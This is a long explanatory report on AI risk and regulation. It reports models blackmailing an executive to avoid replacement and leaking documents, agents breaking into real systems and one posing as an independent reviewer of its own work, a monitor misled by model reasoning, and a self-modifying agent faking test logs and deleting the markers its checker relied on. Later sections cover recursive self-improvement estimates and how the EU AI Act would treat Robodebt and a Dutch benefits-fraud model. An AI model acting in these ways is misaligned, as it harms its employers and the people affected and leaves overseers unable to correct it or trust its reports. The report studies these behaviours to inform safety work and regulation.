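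The researchers varied whether the model's instructions conflicted with the company's plans and whether the company was going to replace the model. In one such conflict, the model was supposed to promote American interests, but the company was turning to a global strategy. When the model faced both a conflict and replacement, Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash each blackmailed the executive in 96% of runs. The rate was 80% for OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and 79% for DeepSeek-R1, but other models had much lower rates.

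Either the threat of replacement or a conflict of goals could be enough by itself to lead models to cause harm. Some models resorted to blackmail when they faced replacement by a system with the same goal. In a separate scenario, a conflict of goals led models to leak confidential documents to a competitor, even without any threat of replacement. With neither pressure, only Gemini 2.5 Flash still blackmailed anyone, and no model leaked documents.

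This is good evidence that a conflict can lead an otherwise well-behaved agent to act against its employer. The researchers did not compare a goal that could be finished with one that couldn't, so the experiment provides little evidence about open-ended goals. In the control condition, a broad job and access to a company's email were not enough to lead most models to blackmail.

Critics called the scenarios contrived, and the researchers largely agreed. They had placed the affair and the shutdown close together and left the model few other ways to achieve its goal. They also knew of no such behaviour in real use. In *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), Summerfield and colleagues criticised research on scheming AI more broadly, comparing it to early studies of language in apes, which relied too heavily on anecdotes and lacked proper controls. *Agentic Misalignment* did have controls, so the criticism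 about controls applies less to it.

A more serious problem is that models may behave differently when a situation looks like a test. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of runs when it wrote that the situation was real, and in 6.5% when it wrote that it was being tested. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released a few months later, almost never misbehaved in these scenarios, but it also often wrote that it seemed to be in a test, so its better results may partly reflect being better at detecting tests.

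By contrast, in the 2026 results from Anthropic's simulated hacking exercise, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions only after writing that their surroundings were fake. Perhaps an agent has a reason to behave well when it suspects its ethics are being tested, but sees nobody to hurt when it thinks the computers it is attacking are fake. Whatever the reason, developers can't assume that models will always behave better, or always behave worse, in reality than in tests.

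Part of the criticism does not apply to the intrusions, because the victims were real and nobody had designed the incidents to provoke misbehaviour. But the intrusions do not confirm the blackmail scenario, because the Claude models had no known conflict with Anthropic, faced no threat of replacement, and were still doing the task they had been given.

### Misconfiguration, misalignment or too much capability

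Some people see the intrusions mainly as failures of containment. McKerchar's *When AI doesn't know the target is real*, written for the security company Sophos, argues that the old fundamentals of computer security still decide the outcome. He is right in one important respect about the four Claude incidents, since Anthropic still believes that none would have happened in properly isolated test environments, whatever the models were inclined to do.

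A configuration mistake can't explain the Hugging Face breach, though, because OpenAI's models got out on their own. It also can't explain what happened in July, when the UK government's AI Security Institute ran a test that deliberately gave agents internet access. The institute, quoted by Willison, found 19 cases of unsanctioned action on the live internet across 122 attempts. In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to deceive the people running a public software project, partly by posing as an independent reviewer of its own work. The attempts failed, and the institute knows of no real harm. The deception still made this behaviour worse than Anthropic's own four incidents, in which Anthropic had found no concealment.

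The Gemini incidents began with a similar mistake by the same testing company, which makes them a useful comparison. By Google's account, Gemini stopped each time it identified the target as real, while Opus 4.7 continued. If so, the model's behaviour affected the harm even when access was much the same. However, the exercises were not identical, and the research model also appeared to behave well until Anthropic replayed its decision to stop.

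Politicians have been less willing to excuse the mistake. In a letter, the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) called such misconfigurations unacceptable and asked for federal standards on testing, containment and disclosure. Those standards would help with most of these cases, but a rule requiring isolation would not help where the isolation fails.

The Hugging Face breach is the best evidence that capability can outrun limits on access. OpenAI had not given its models a route to the internet, but they could find one. For an agent that can hack, access therefore includes whatever it is able to break into, as well as what its owner has granted. The Claude models, by contrast, used basic methods through a connection that was already open, so their cases show less about capability. (The Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons leaves cyber tools out, although an agent like this can do harm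 far from where anyone released it.)

Misconfiguration and misalignment could both explain the intrusions, and each suggests a different fix. Better isolation removes an agent's easiest way out, while clear limits on scope and a way to quit make the agent less likely to look for another. Both fixes become less reliable as agents get better at finding flaws and arguing their way around instructions. A regulator who blamed only misconfiguration would miss the agents' tendency to look for a way out, but focusing only on misalignment might lead to neglect of isolation, the simplest precaution.

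Anthropic warns that misalignment in more capable systems could cause more extreme harm. The company has signed an agreement with METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, for an independent investigation of the four Claude incidents.

Monitoring can limit the harm. Anthropic found that its new monitors, which block actions as they happen, reliably catch this kind of behaviour. But a model's reasoning can mislead a monitor. An older monitor, an AI system that reads the records of runs afterwards, flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, apparently because it accepted the model's written claims that nothing was real. When the researchers removed the model's reasoning and left only its actions, the same monitor flagged about half.

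## Self-modification: agents that rewrite their own code and AI that builds AI

As far as anyone has reported, the agents that broke into real systems in 2026 did not rewrite themselves to do it. Self-modification could make such agents harder to predict or contain, but the term covers several activities with different consequences.

An agent can edit its scaffold, the ordinary program that gives the model its tools, instructions and sequence of steps. A model can change its own weights by writing its training data and choosing its training settings. AI systems can also do the research that produces a new model, which may leave those systems unchanged.

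### An agent that edits its own scaffold

In 2003 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber described the Gödel machine, a program that rewrites its own code once it has proved that the rewrite will improve its expected results. Nobody managed to build a practical one, because such proofs are too hard to find for realistic programs. *Darwin Godel Machine* (Zhang et al., 2025) replaced the proof with a test. Its system changes its code, measures whether the result works, and keeps a record.

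It began with a simple coding agent, which ran on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and had one tool for running commands and another for editing files. In each round, software picks agents from an archive, favouring those with high scores and those with few descendants. A model proposes an improvement based on a task that each chosen agent failed, and the agent adds it to a copy of its own code. The new agent attempts a set of coding tasks. If it can still edit code, it joins the archive with its score. Otherwise, the software discards it.

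After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of the tasks from SWE-bench, a set of real software bugs, compared with 20% for the original. On Polyglot, a test in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The agents made improvements that a human engineer might have made, such as editing part of a file instead of replacing all of it, and making several attempts and choosing the best. Shao and colleagues found that a similar workflow change sharply reduced refusals of harmful requests, an effect that a coding benchmark would not reveal.

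Zhang and colleagues also tested how much it mattered that improved agents made the edits. When the original agent made every edit, the score still reached 39%. When they kept only the latest agent instead of an archive, the score reached 23%. Most of the gain therefore didn't require agents to get better at improving themselves, and the archive seems to have mattered more. It let the search return to an agent that looked mediocre but later had good descendants.

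The researchers kept the Claude model's weights fixed and did not let the agents alter the software that chose parents and maintained the archive. The agents worked in isolated environments with time limits. A run on SWE-bench took about two weeks and cost around $22,000.

Some agents still cheated. They sometimes claimed to have tested their code when they had not, and even wrote fake test logs. When the researchers set the system the goal of reducing these false claims, they used a checker that relied on markers in the agent's records of tool use. One agent earned a perfect score by removing the code that recorded the markers, against its instructions, so the checker could no longer detect false claims. The researchers found the trick because the archive preserved every change. The trick would not have worked if the agent had been unable to change the recording code, so the failure depended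 on access as well as self-modification.

Later systems removed some of the remaining limits. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey, describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which uses the results of an agent's descendants to guide the search, and Live-SWE-Agent, which changes its own tools while working on a problem. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) reports that Hyperagents, a 2026 system, makes the modification procedure itself editable and improved performance in several domains. If self-modification differs from learning in who writes the procedure for change, Hyperagents fully counts as self-modification, but the Darwin Gödel Machine only partly does.

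### A model that writes its own training data

Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Adapting Language Models*, introduced SEAL, a method that changes a model's weights. In one experiment, the model read a passage and wrote notes on its implications. Software trained a copy of the model on those notes, then asked the copy questions about the passage without showing it the text. If the answers improved, reinforcement learning made the model more likely to write similar notes. Zweiger and colleagues call the notes and any training settings the model chooses a "self-edit".

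The model answered 33.5% of the questions correctly after training on the passages alone, and 39.7% after training on its own notes as well. Two rounds of reinforcement learning then taught it to write better notes, which raised its score to 47.0%, slightly above the 46.3% it got with notes by GPT-4.1, a much larger model. But as it trained on one passage after another, it got worse at answering questions about the earlier ones.

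People supplied the passages and questions, and the rule for turning notes into new weights was fixed. A follow-up paper, *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026), notes that a self-edit could in principle be any program, including one that rebuilds the scaffold. It still limits the model to producing training data and settings, because arbitrary self-edits are hard to construct and evaluate.

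An engineer can read a change to a scaffold line by line, as Zhang and colleagues did when they found the deleted markers. Nobody can read a change to millions of weights that way, but developers can read the notes that produced it and, if they kept the old weights, restore them. SEAL's changes are therefore harder to inspect than the Darwin Gödel Machine's, but not necessarily harder to reverse.

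### From an intelligence explosion to a number called *r*

Neither system could build a better model from scratch, which takes a lot of computing power and many researchers. If AI did the researchers' work, each model could help build a more capable one. The British mathematician I. J. Good set out the argument in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that surpassed people at every intellectual activity could design even better machines. Good expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow. He called the machine the last invention people would need to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

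Good's argument does not show that the improvements would get faster. A better machine does more research, but the easiest discoveries may already have been made. In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Tom Davidson and Daniel Eth asked what would happen if the number of chips stayed the same and AI improved only through better software (algorithms, training methods and data).

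Let *r* be the number of times software doubles in efficiency when the total research done so far doubles. Suppose AI does all the research, and software that is twice as efficient lets the same chips do twice as much research per month. Each doubling then has two effects:

- The next doubling needs 2^(1/*r*) times as much research as the last.
- AI does research twice as fast.

The next doubling therefore takes 2^(1/*r*) / 2 = 2^(1/*r* − 1) times as long. If *r* is 1.2, this factor is 2^(−0.167), or about 0.89, so progress accelerates. If *r* is 0.8, the factor is 2^0.25, or about 1.19, and progress slows down even though AI does all the work. The table assumes, for illustration, that the first doubling takes six months.

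| *r* | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Tenth doubling | Ten doublings in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.19 | 29 months | 12 years |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 6 months | 5 years |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 2 months | 3 years |

Small differences in *r* matter a lot because they compound. With *r* fixed at 1.2, the formula gives infinitely many doublings within about four and a half years. That is impossible, so *r* would have to fall as software approached its limits. The question is how far software could improve before then.

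Estimates of *r* fall on both sides of 1. The research group Epoch AI estimated it from past progress at about 1.4 for image recognition and about 0.8 for a chess engine. In a companion paper to Davidson and Eth's, Davidson and Tom Houlden used a range from 0.4 to 3.6, with a central estimate of 1.2. That range includes both a rapid explosion and a steady slowdown. The historical figures also come from research done by people, so they may not apply to language models improved by other language models.

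### Whether computing power is the bottleneck

Researchers need to test their ideas, and tests on large models use many chips. If a shortage of chips limits research, a million AI researchers would spend much of their time waiting for results. This is the most serious objection to the argument from *r*, because the formula assumes that doubling research labour doubles research.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, uses a simple model in which labour and computing power for experiments matter about equally. With the supply of chips fixed, doubling the labour then multiplies total research by only √2, or about 1.41. In the earlier calculation, that means dividing by 1.41 instead of 2, and at *r* = 1.2 each doubling takes about 1.26 times as long as the last. Progress would accelerate only if *r* were above 2. (An estimate of *r* that already allows for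 scarce chips should not be adjusted again.)

However, better software may also reduce the computing power each experiment needs. If the same chips can run twice as many useful experiments, both labour and experiments double and the original formula applies. Much therefore depends on whether researchers can learn enough about large models from small experiments. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu (2025) tried to settle this with data from four AI companies, but got opposite answers under two sets of assumptions. Labour could substitute for computing power quite easily under one set, but hardly at all under the other, in which useful experiments had to be near the scale of the largest models.

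### How much of the research AI does now

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, says in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that AI now writes most of the code at the major AI companies. Its share of the research is harder to measure. Writing code faster helps less if researchers then wait for chips or choose the wrong experiment.

The best outside evidence comes from METR, which spent 11 weeks in 2026 studying how much AI was accelerating research at Anthropic. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) recounts that METR's staff examined internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. METR estimated that Anthropic's models had been improving about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the year before, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. The estimated increase in the rate of improvement ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR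 analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 times when METR included other companies' models.

Outsiders can't fully check this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that METR saw no bottleneck or strong diminishing returns that would stop the acceleration, but that Anthropic also redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. That analysis would be especially useful for judging whether *r* is above 1. A single doubling of speed isn't enough to tell, because a one-off gain from new tools could look the same for a while.

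Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on the assessment, uses its result to estimate how much AI must be helping each researcher. Progress comes from larger training runs as well as better algorithms, so doubling its overall pace requires algorithms to improve perhaps two to three times as fast. In her simple model, labour must rise by the square of that, or roughly four to nine times. Researchers also use up ideas faster, so her rough estimate is about ten times. Anthropic's staff informally report about twelve. The agreement between these figures is weaker evidence than it appears, because people judge their own productivity poorly and Cotra's figure depends heavily on how much weight the model gives to labour.

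Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at the point where AI has doubled progress, and the company told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" it. Cotra thinks the company already has. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the models Anthropic had by 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe but, more cautiously than Cotra, finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

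Models are improving fastest at work that a computer can check. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) measured METR's "time horizon", which is how long a task takes a skilled person when a model has a 50% chance of completing it. The horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months and had reached up to 27 hours for public models. METR also asked models to design new tests of AI, but its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Good's argument assumes machines that can do all of the research. If people still have to choose the questions, the speed of the loop depends partly on them.

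OpenAI reports similarly uneven results from its own work. In *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, OpenAI said it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern" that can do well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that take a skilled researcher a few days. The company aims to have an automated researcher by March 2028. People still set the priorities, judge which results to pursue and decide whether to deploy a system. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that, in a November update, agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours but failed 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference (running trained models).

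Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that figures like these undermine forecasts of imminent superintelligence. An extrapolation from METR's chart gives the best models a time horizon of 26.7 hours at 80% reliability. Naam calculates that this is 133 times what OpenAI measured on real internal work, which would make OpenAI's figure about 12 minutes.

The demand for 80% reliability explains part of the gap. An agent that finishes a three-hour task half the time is very useful to a researcher who can spot the failures. It is much less useful in a loop without people, where each step depends on the one before. If each step succeeds 80% of the time, ten in a row will succeed only about 11% of the time. Naam's evidence is therefore stronger against full automation soon than against METR's finding that AI already speeds up human researchers. Naam's evidence also comes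 from OpenAI and Google, and Anthropic may be ahead of both.

### Anthropic's two-week wait and six-week delay

In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to slow automated AI research. It warned that progress might outpace people's ability to understand or control the resulting systems, and that competition made it hard for any one company to slow down alone.

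On 30 November Anthropic announced two measures of its own. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) also proposed legislation with speed limits to prevent "full" recursive self-improvement, in which models build their successors without human involvement or understanding. Amodei does not think AI can do this yet. He suggests requiring companies to wait, initially for 60 to 90 days, before using a significantly more capable model to improve future ones. As an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it for capabilities research.

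The company also delayed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes Amodei as saying the delay was mainly to improve the security of the model's weights and the quality of its alignment. No incident had prompted the delay. Amodei called six weeks very substantial in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

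The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, calculated how much time these measures would buy. The pretraining delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, although Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks the model underestimates this slightly. The delay is so small because Anthropic can continue its research on algorithms in the meantime. Waiting periods slow the research itself, so they do more in the group's model:

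| Waiting period, applied to every new model | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

Gould and Bostock (2026) used the same group's model in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* and found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. The effect is limited because researchers can keep using the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse. All these forecasts come from one model of how AI speeds up research, so they don't confirm one another. They would also change if chips turned out to be the main bottleneck.

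Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers the 14-day offer hopelessly inadequate. If, as he supposes, six more generations of Claude come between the start of rapid self-improvement and extremely capable AI, the waits would total 84 days. The offer would add little time. Its main value may be practice, which Lifland also mentions, because Anthropic has to decide which models count, stop its own researchers from using them and show that it has done so. The pretraining delay should be judged differently, because a few weeks could be enough to fix a known security weakness even if they barely change when dangerous capabilities arrive.

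### A multiplier that can also take away time

Self-modification amplifies the risks an agent already poses, so letting an agent edit its own scaffold adds little danger when the agent has very little access. The Darwin Gödel Machine's agents rewrote themselves for two weeks in isolated environments, and the worst known result was a false score.

When an agent has more access, self-modification can make harm considerably more likely, because the agent may remove its own safeguards, much as Zhang and colleagues' agent deleted the markers. The practical response is to keep approvals, spending limits, logs and monitors in software that the agent cannot edit or break into.

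Like learning after deployment, self-modification makes earlier tests less informative. The Darwin Gödel Machine more than doubled its score on SWE-bench without changing its model. A developer who had tested only the model, or the model with its original scaffold, would have underestimated what the later agent could do. Tests should cover the whole agent, and the operator should repeat them after significant changes to the scaffold.

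AI that does AI research is harder to classify. The EU AI Act also mentions models that train other models when it discusses systemic risk. In one possible threat specific to AI that does AI research, a model with a hidden flaw helps write the training data and tests for its successor. The successor inherits the flaw, and the tests miss it. Reverting to the previous version would not help, because it has the same flaw. Even here, the harm begins with misalignment or an ordinary mistake, and automation makes it spread further and last longer.

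The larger effect of automated AI research is to shorten the time people have to respond to every other threat. Anthropic took about seven months to discover one of Claude's break-ins. If models improve twice as fast, seven months brings as much progress as fourteen months did before, so a company may find a fault in a model after using it to build much more capable ones. A regulator should therefore treat self-modification in a single product as a reason to examine that product's access and tests more closely, but should rank automated AI research near the top as a separate threat. How fast automated research could progress depends on *r* and on the supply of chips, and Anthropic has redacted evidence about bottlenecks that would help outsiders estimate that speed.

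## What the EU AI Act counts as an AI system, tested on two welfare scandals

A regulator can examine a product's access and tests only if the law covers the product. The EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, regulates "AI systems" and leaves other software to other laws. It defines AI systems mostly by how the software works. Two welfare scandals are a good test of this definition, because the Australian government used a fixed rule and the Dutch government used a model that learned from data.

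### How the definition narrowed

When the European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed the Act in April 2021, it defined AI as software developed with any of the techniques listed in Annex I. The list had three groups:

- machine learning
- logic- and knowledge-based methods, including expert systems, which apply rules collected from human specialists
- statistical approaches, Bayesian estimation, and search and optimisation methods

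The statistical group was so broad that it could include a spreadsheet that fits a straight line to last year's sales, and critics objected that the Act would regulate ordinary software.

The Council, which represents the member states' governments, dropped that group in December 2022. Its version required a system to have some autonomy and to "infer" how to reach its objectives, using machine learning or logic- and knowledge-based methods. The European Parliament's version of June 2023 listed no techniques and stayed close to the definition used by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. The final text of 2024 follows the OECD's revised wording, which by then also required inference.

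The techniques returned in recital 12, one of the explanatory paragraphs before the articles. It lists machine learning and logic- and knowledge-based approaches as techniques that enable inference, and it excludes systems that only carry out rules written entirely by people.

### Seven elements and one filter

The final definition, in Article 3(1), has seven elements. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025), published in February and formally adopted in July, explains each one. The table applies them to a digital thermostat that switches a boiler on below 19 degrees. The answers are rough judgements.

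| Element | What it means | Does the thermostat have it? |
|---|---|---|
| Machine-based | It runs on hardware and software | Yes |
| Varying levels of autonomy | It has some independence from people | Arguably, since nobody approves each switch |
| May exhibit adaptiveness | It can learn while in use, but doesn't have to | No, but this doesn't matter |
| Explicit or implicit objectives | It has a goal, which its developers may or may not have stated | Yes |
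| Infers how to generate outputs | It uses machine learning or logic- and knowledge-based methods | No |
| Outputs such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions | It produces something of this sort | Yes, a decision to heat |
| Can influence physical or virtual environments | Its outputs affect something | Yes |

The thermostat clearly fails only on inference. Most other fixed-rule software would give much the same answers, so inference does nearly all the sorting.

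Under the Act, an AI system "may" show adaptiveness, meaning that it learns after deployment, so a spam filter with frozen weights counts as AI just as much as one that retrains every night. That seems right, because a model can do harm without changing. Epic's sepsis alarm had fixed weights when it missed two-thirds of the cases in Michigan.

However, the definition gives little idea of how dangerous a system is. It treats open-ended and narrow goals alike, and almost any access counts as being able to influence an environment. The Act ranks risks in separate provisions, mainly by what people use a system for.

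### Where the line blurs

The guidelines put several sorts of software outside the definition:

- Basic data processing follows explicit instructions, as when a database finds every customer who bought a product last month.
- Classical heuristics are practical shortcuts to a good enough answer. One example is a chess program that looks ahead and scores positions with a formula instead of learning from data.
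- Simple prediction means forecasts that a basic statistical rule could match, such as using last week's average temperature to predict tomorrow's.
- Some systems that speed up established mathematical methods also fall outside, including machine learning that helps a conventional weather model run faster.

Expert systems can count as AI systems under the Act, even though they aren't trained on data. An early medical diagnosis program might have one rule that links a fever and a stiff neck to possible meningitis, and another that recommends a test whenever meningitis is possible. By chaining these rules, the program reaches a conclusion about a patient its programmers never considered, whereas a database search only carries out an instruction. The distinction is weak, since people wrote each rule in the chain. The guidelines also refer in passing to "non-AI medical device expert systems",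 and they list search methods among the AI techniques while excluding the chess program, which works by searching.

Regression is the most awkward case. Logistic regression, for example, can estimate the probability *P* that a benefit claim contains a mistake:

*P* = 1 / (1 + e^−(*a* + *b*₁*x*₁ + *b*₂*x*₂ + …))

Each *x* is a fact about the claimant, such as income or number of children, and software chooses *a* and the *b*s to fit past claims. Textbooks treat this as supervised learning, in which a model learns from examples with known answers, and the guidelines treat supervised learning as AI. But the guidelines also mention "linear or logistic regression methods" in the passage on systems that fall outside the definition because they do not go beyond basic data processing. According to the guidelines, one sign that a system belongs in this group is that people have used it in an established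 way for many years. The passage may be meant only for software that speeds up other calculations, but its wording allows a broader reading.

Suppose a council scores housing claims by adding two points for every missed rent payment and one for every recent move. The score is a fixed rule if an official chose the points, but machine learning, or perhaps just regression, if software estimated them from past claims. Claimants get the same scores either way, but the explanation they can get differs. An official can give a reason for counting moves, while the past claims show only that people who moved made more mistakes.

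The exclusion for simple prediction is odder, because it depends on performance. A trained model that predicts no better than an average might fall outside the Act, even though a bad predictor can do more harm than a good one. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the definition's meaning.

### Robodebt's averages

Between July 2015 and November 2019, under a scheme that became known as Robodebt, the Australian government used an automated system to look for people it had overpaid in benefits. A person's benefit depended on what they earned each fortnight, but the government took its income figures from the tax office, which did not break them down by fortnight. The Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021) explains that the system spread the tax office's figure evenly across the fortnights and compared the result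 with the income the person had reported at the time.

Suppose someone earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses the job and claims benefits for the other 13 fortnights, truthfully reporting no income. The year's earnings of A$26,000 average A$1,000 a fortnight, so the system wrongly calculates that the person had A$1,000 of undeclared income in every fortnight on benefits. Averaging works for people with steady pay, but many people on benefits have casual or occasional work. The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* points out that averaging was also a problem for students, because the tax year and the academic year don't coincide.

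The government then asked the person to explain the difference, for periods as far back as 2010. If they did not provide enough information, it decided they owed a debt and took the money from later benefits, tax refunds and bank accounts. According to Beach's (2026) judgment in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, the government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and recovered about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. The judge also referred to many documented cases of deaths connected to these debts.

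The software did what its designers intended. In late 2014, before the scheme began, government lawyers warned that averaging might not be consistent with the law, which required actual fortnightly income. A note to ministers in February 2015 mentioned that the law would need to change. By early March, the proposal for Cabinet no longer mentioned averaging and falsely stated that how income was assessed would stay the same. A tribunal later repeatedly rejected debts that relied on averaging, but the government kept using it.

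The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry, concluded in 2023 that averaging, as the scheme used it, was neither accurate nor lawful. The preface to its report, quoted in APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), describes "dishonesty and collusion" to hide the lack of a legal basis, and criticises watchdogs such as the Ombudsman for failing to hinder the scheme. In March 2026 the National Anti-Corruption Commission announced in *NACC publishes investigation report into Robodebt referrals* (2026) that two of six people it had investigated had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. One had misled officials preparing the Cabinet submission, and the other the Ombudsman.

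In 2020 the government cancelled the debts, promised refunds and agreed to pay another A$112 million to settle a class action. The judge who approved that settlement in June 2021 saw little evidence that officials had known the scheme was unlawful, and thought a "stuff-up" more likely than a conspiracy. The Royal Commission then uncovered thousands of documents that supported a stronger claim. In June 2026 the Federal Court approved a second settlement of up to A$548.5 million, including A$475 million in compensation. The broadcaster SBS reported that about 125,000 people had registered for it.

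Eligible people can generally choose between an individual assessment and a fixed payment of A$1,000 or A$1,750. Fixed payments are expected between October 2026 and March 2027, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*. Individual payments should start in mid-2028, more than eight years after the scheme ended.

### A risk score for Dutch parents

About 583,000 households in the Netherlands received a childcare benefit, according to a 2020 investigation by the Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens). For years the tax authority wrongly treated thousands of parents as fraudsters or made them repay a whole year's benefit over a small mistake. Some families had to repay tens of thousands of euros. In December 2020 a parliamentary committee called this an unprecedented injustice, and the government resigned the following month.

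A trained model had helped choose which claims officials checked. Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2021), a letter from the finance ministry to parliament, explains how it worked. From April 2013 to November 2019, the model gave draft decisions on childcare and housing benefits a score between 0 and 1 every month. Staff had trained it on thousands of claims that officials had already found correct or incorrect. It used indicators such as income, number of children and the distance between home and childcare. Training determined each indicator's weight in the resulting scorecard, according to Ministerie van Financiën's *Gegevensbeschermingseffectbeoordeling* (2021), a data protection assessment.

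Most claims had very low scores, with an average of 0.05. Officials checked the highest-scoring claims, and how many they checked depended on available staff. Until an official had finished the check, a new claimant got no money and an existing claimant did not get a requested increase. The wait could last several months. The officials saw neither the score nor the reason for the selection. They could ask for documents, and if a family did not send them, or the office failed to record them properly, officials might wrongly cut the benefit.

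About 79,000 people went through such checks between 2014 and 2019, according to Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2022). The model never decided by itself whether someone was entitled to a benefit, but it disproportionately selected single people, people on low incomes and people without Dutch citizenship.

One indicator recorded whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. A "no" raised the score, though never enough by itself to trigger a check. Staff periodically retrained the model on newly checked claims, including some it had selected and some chosen at random. As the model received more examples of correct claims from non-citizens, the indicator lost influence, and staff removed it from the childcare model in October 2018. Retraining therefore reduced a bias that people had built in, but it did not eliminate the problem. The age of a person's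 citizen service number was another indicator, and it showed how long they had been in the country.

The data protection authority ruled in 2020 that the use of nationality had been unlawful and discriminatory, and it later fined the finance minister. The government set up a compensation programme that pays recognised victims at least €30,000. The finance ministry expected to complete the full assessments by the end of 2025, except those for hard-to-reach parents, which would continue into 2026.

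### How much of the Dutch harm came from the model

The harm was severe mostly because of the law and the officials who applied it. Until late 2019, officials could stop and reclaim childcare benefit because a document was missing or a parent had not paid a small part of their own contribution. In its 2021 letter, the ministry linked the large repayments to the harshness of the system.

Parents could also get into trouble without being selected by the model. In some cases, investigators who suspected a childminding agency of fraud stopped the benefits of the families who used it. The model selected about 5,400 recognised victims for checks, out of well over 30,000 victims in total, so most victims seem to have become involved in some other way.

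That comparison may understate the model's influence. In 2022 the ministry admitted that staff had also given the scores to a team involved in starting fraud investigations, contrary to what it had told parliament a few months earlier. It hired the consultancy PwC to trace the scores (Ministerie van Financiën, *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Financiën*, 2023), but PwC could not fully establish from the available records how widely the scores had spread. The comparison could also overstate the model's influence, since some of the 5,400 would have become victims without it.

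The model made harm more likely, particularly for poor and foreign families, but the harm was ruinous because of the law and the officials. If a lottery had replaced the model, officials would have checked just as many claims, because staffing set the number. They would probably have found fewer mistakes, so fewer families would have faced repayments, and those families would have been more typical of all claimants. If the model had stayed but a missing receipt had cost a family only the value of that receipt, officials would have checked the same people, but the usual harm would have been a delayed payment.

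In Australia, by contrast, the formula itself produced the false debts. The simpler system was the more direct cause of harm.

### Which system the Act would cover

The Act did not exist when either scheme was running, and it does not apply to the Australian government. If an EU country built both systems today, the Robodebt formula would almost certainly fall outside the definition, because dividing income by the number of fortnights and comparing two figures is basic data processing. Calling the average a prediction of someone's fortnightly income would not change this, because the guidelines give predicting with an average as an example of the simple prediction they exclude.

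Robodebt did not chain rules together to reach a new conclusion, which weakens the argument that it resembled an expert system because it contained benefit rules. The case for calling it an AI system would have been stronger under the Act's 2021 draft, which included "statistical approaches". Raymond Sun, a lawyer quoted in IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk*, also says that Robodebt was "not technically an AI system".

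The Dutch model would probably be covered. It learned from labelled examples, and the guidelines list fraud detection trained on labelled transactions as AI. The ministry itself described the model as self-learning, and staff kept retraining it, so its operators would struggle to argue that it was only a scorecard of weighted indicators and therefore a form of regression.

It is harder to say whether the Act covers the model's planned successor, which the ministry tested on 500 housing benefit claims in 2021. The system could select a claim if it met at least one of several indicators, such as three rent changes in quick succession. Staff had chosen the indicators from experience, and the system had no learned weights. The Act might therefore not cover it, even though it did much the same job as the model.

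It was also easier to challenge, because the official knew why the system had selected a claim and told the claimant. A definition that depends on technique could encourage agencies to make this sort of improvement, but it could equally encourage them to avoid the Act by using a badly written rule.

### Whether technique is the wrong filter

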